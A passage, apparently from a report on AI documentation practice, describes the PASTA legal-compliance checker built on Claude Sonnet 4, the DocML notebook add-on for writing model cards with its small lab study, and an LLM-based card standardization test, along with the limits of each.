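Software can also compare a finished document with the law. *PASTA* describes a tool that does this for small teams without lawyers. Users describe their system in a long template based on model cards, which 12 AI practitioners took 28 minutes on average to fill in. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then compares sections of the template with articles of the chosen laws and rates each pair from 0 (complies) to 5 (critical violation). The tool skips pairs that are barely related, such as contact details and an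 article on risk assessment. Checking a system against five sets of rules takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

The researchers compared the tool's ratings with those of experts. The rank correlation was 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for the relevance of a section to an article, and between 87% and 94% of ratings were within one point of the experts'. This agreement is close enough to suggest where a person should look first, but not to settle whether a company complies, since one point on a six-point scale can separate a small ambiguity from a real problem.

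The tool checks only written descriptions of a system. It could flag the chain's description of its data as too thin for the EU AI Act. But if the chain wrote that 65% of qualified men and 64% of qualified women get interviews, the tool could not detect the 100 women left out by the chain's definition of "qualified". Someone with access to the applications would have to find them.

### Prompts and links for people who write documentation

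Another approach is to help people while they write the documentation, which Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested early on in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They examined the documentation of 132 models and found that fewer than 10% described a process for reducing ethical problems or any measurements of them. They then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card with explanations and examples, warns about empty sections, and links the text to the code it describes.

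Sixteen data scientists took part in a laboratory study, and half of them used DocML. The researchers gave everyone a model card with three planted errors and didn't mention the errors.

| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without it (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added something about ethics | 3 people | 0 people |
| Kept the card and notebook consistent in the first task | 6 people | 2 people |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

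The result on ethics is encouraging but weak. One of the three people got access to DocML only at the end because of a technical fault. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, all three would have landed in the same group by chance one time in five. The links helped people find the relevant code and avoid keeping two conflicting versions of the text, but they didn't help anyone catch more errors.

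The researchers had told all 16 participants about model cards beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether reminders make a difference in everyday work. It also lasted only about an hour per person.

In a later test, Toma and colleagues used a language model to rearrange 48 existing cards to fit a standard template. The model kept a median of 93.8% of the items on a checklist of the cards' content and misplaced material in 1.9% of the sections. Standardizing cards this way would make them easier to compare. Neither study followed a card through months of model updates, when help with keeping the chain's links correct would matter most.
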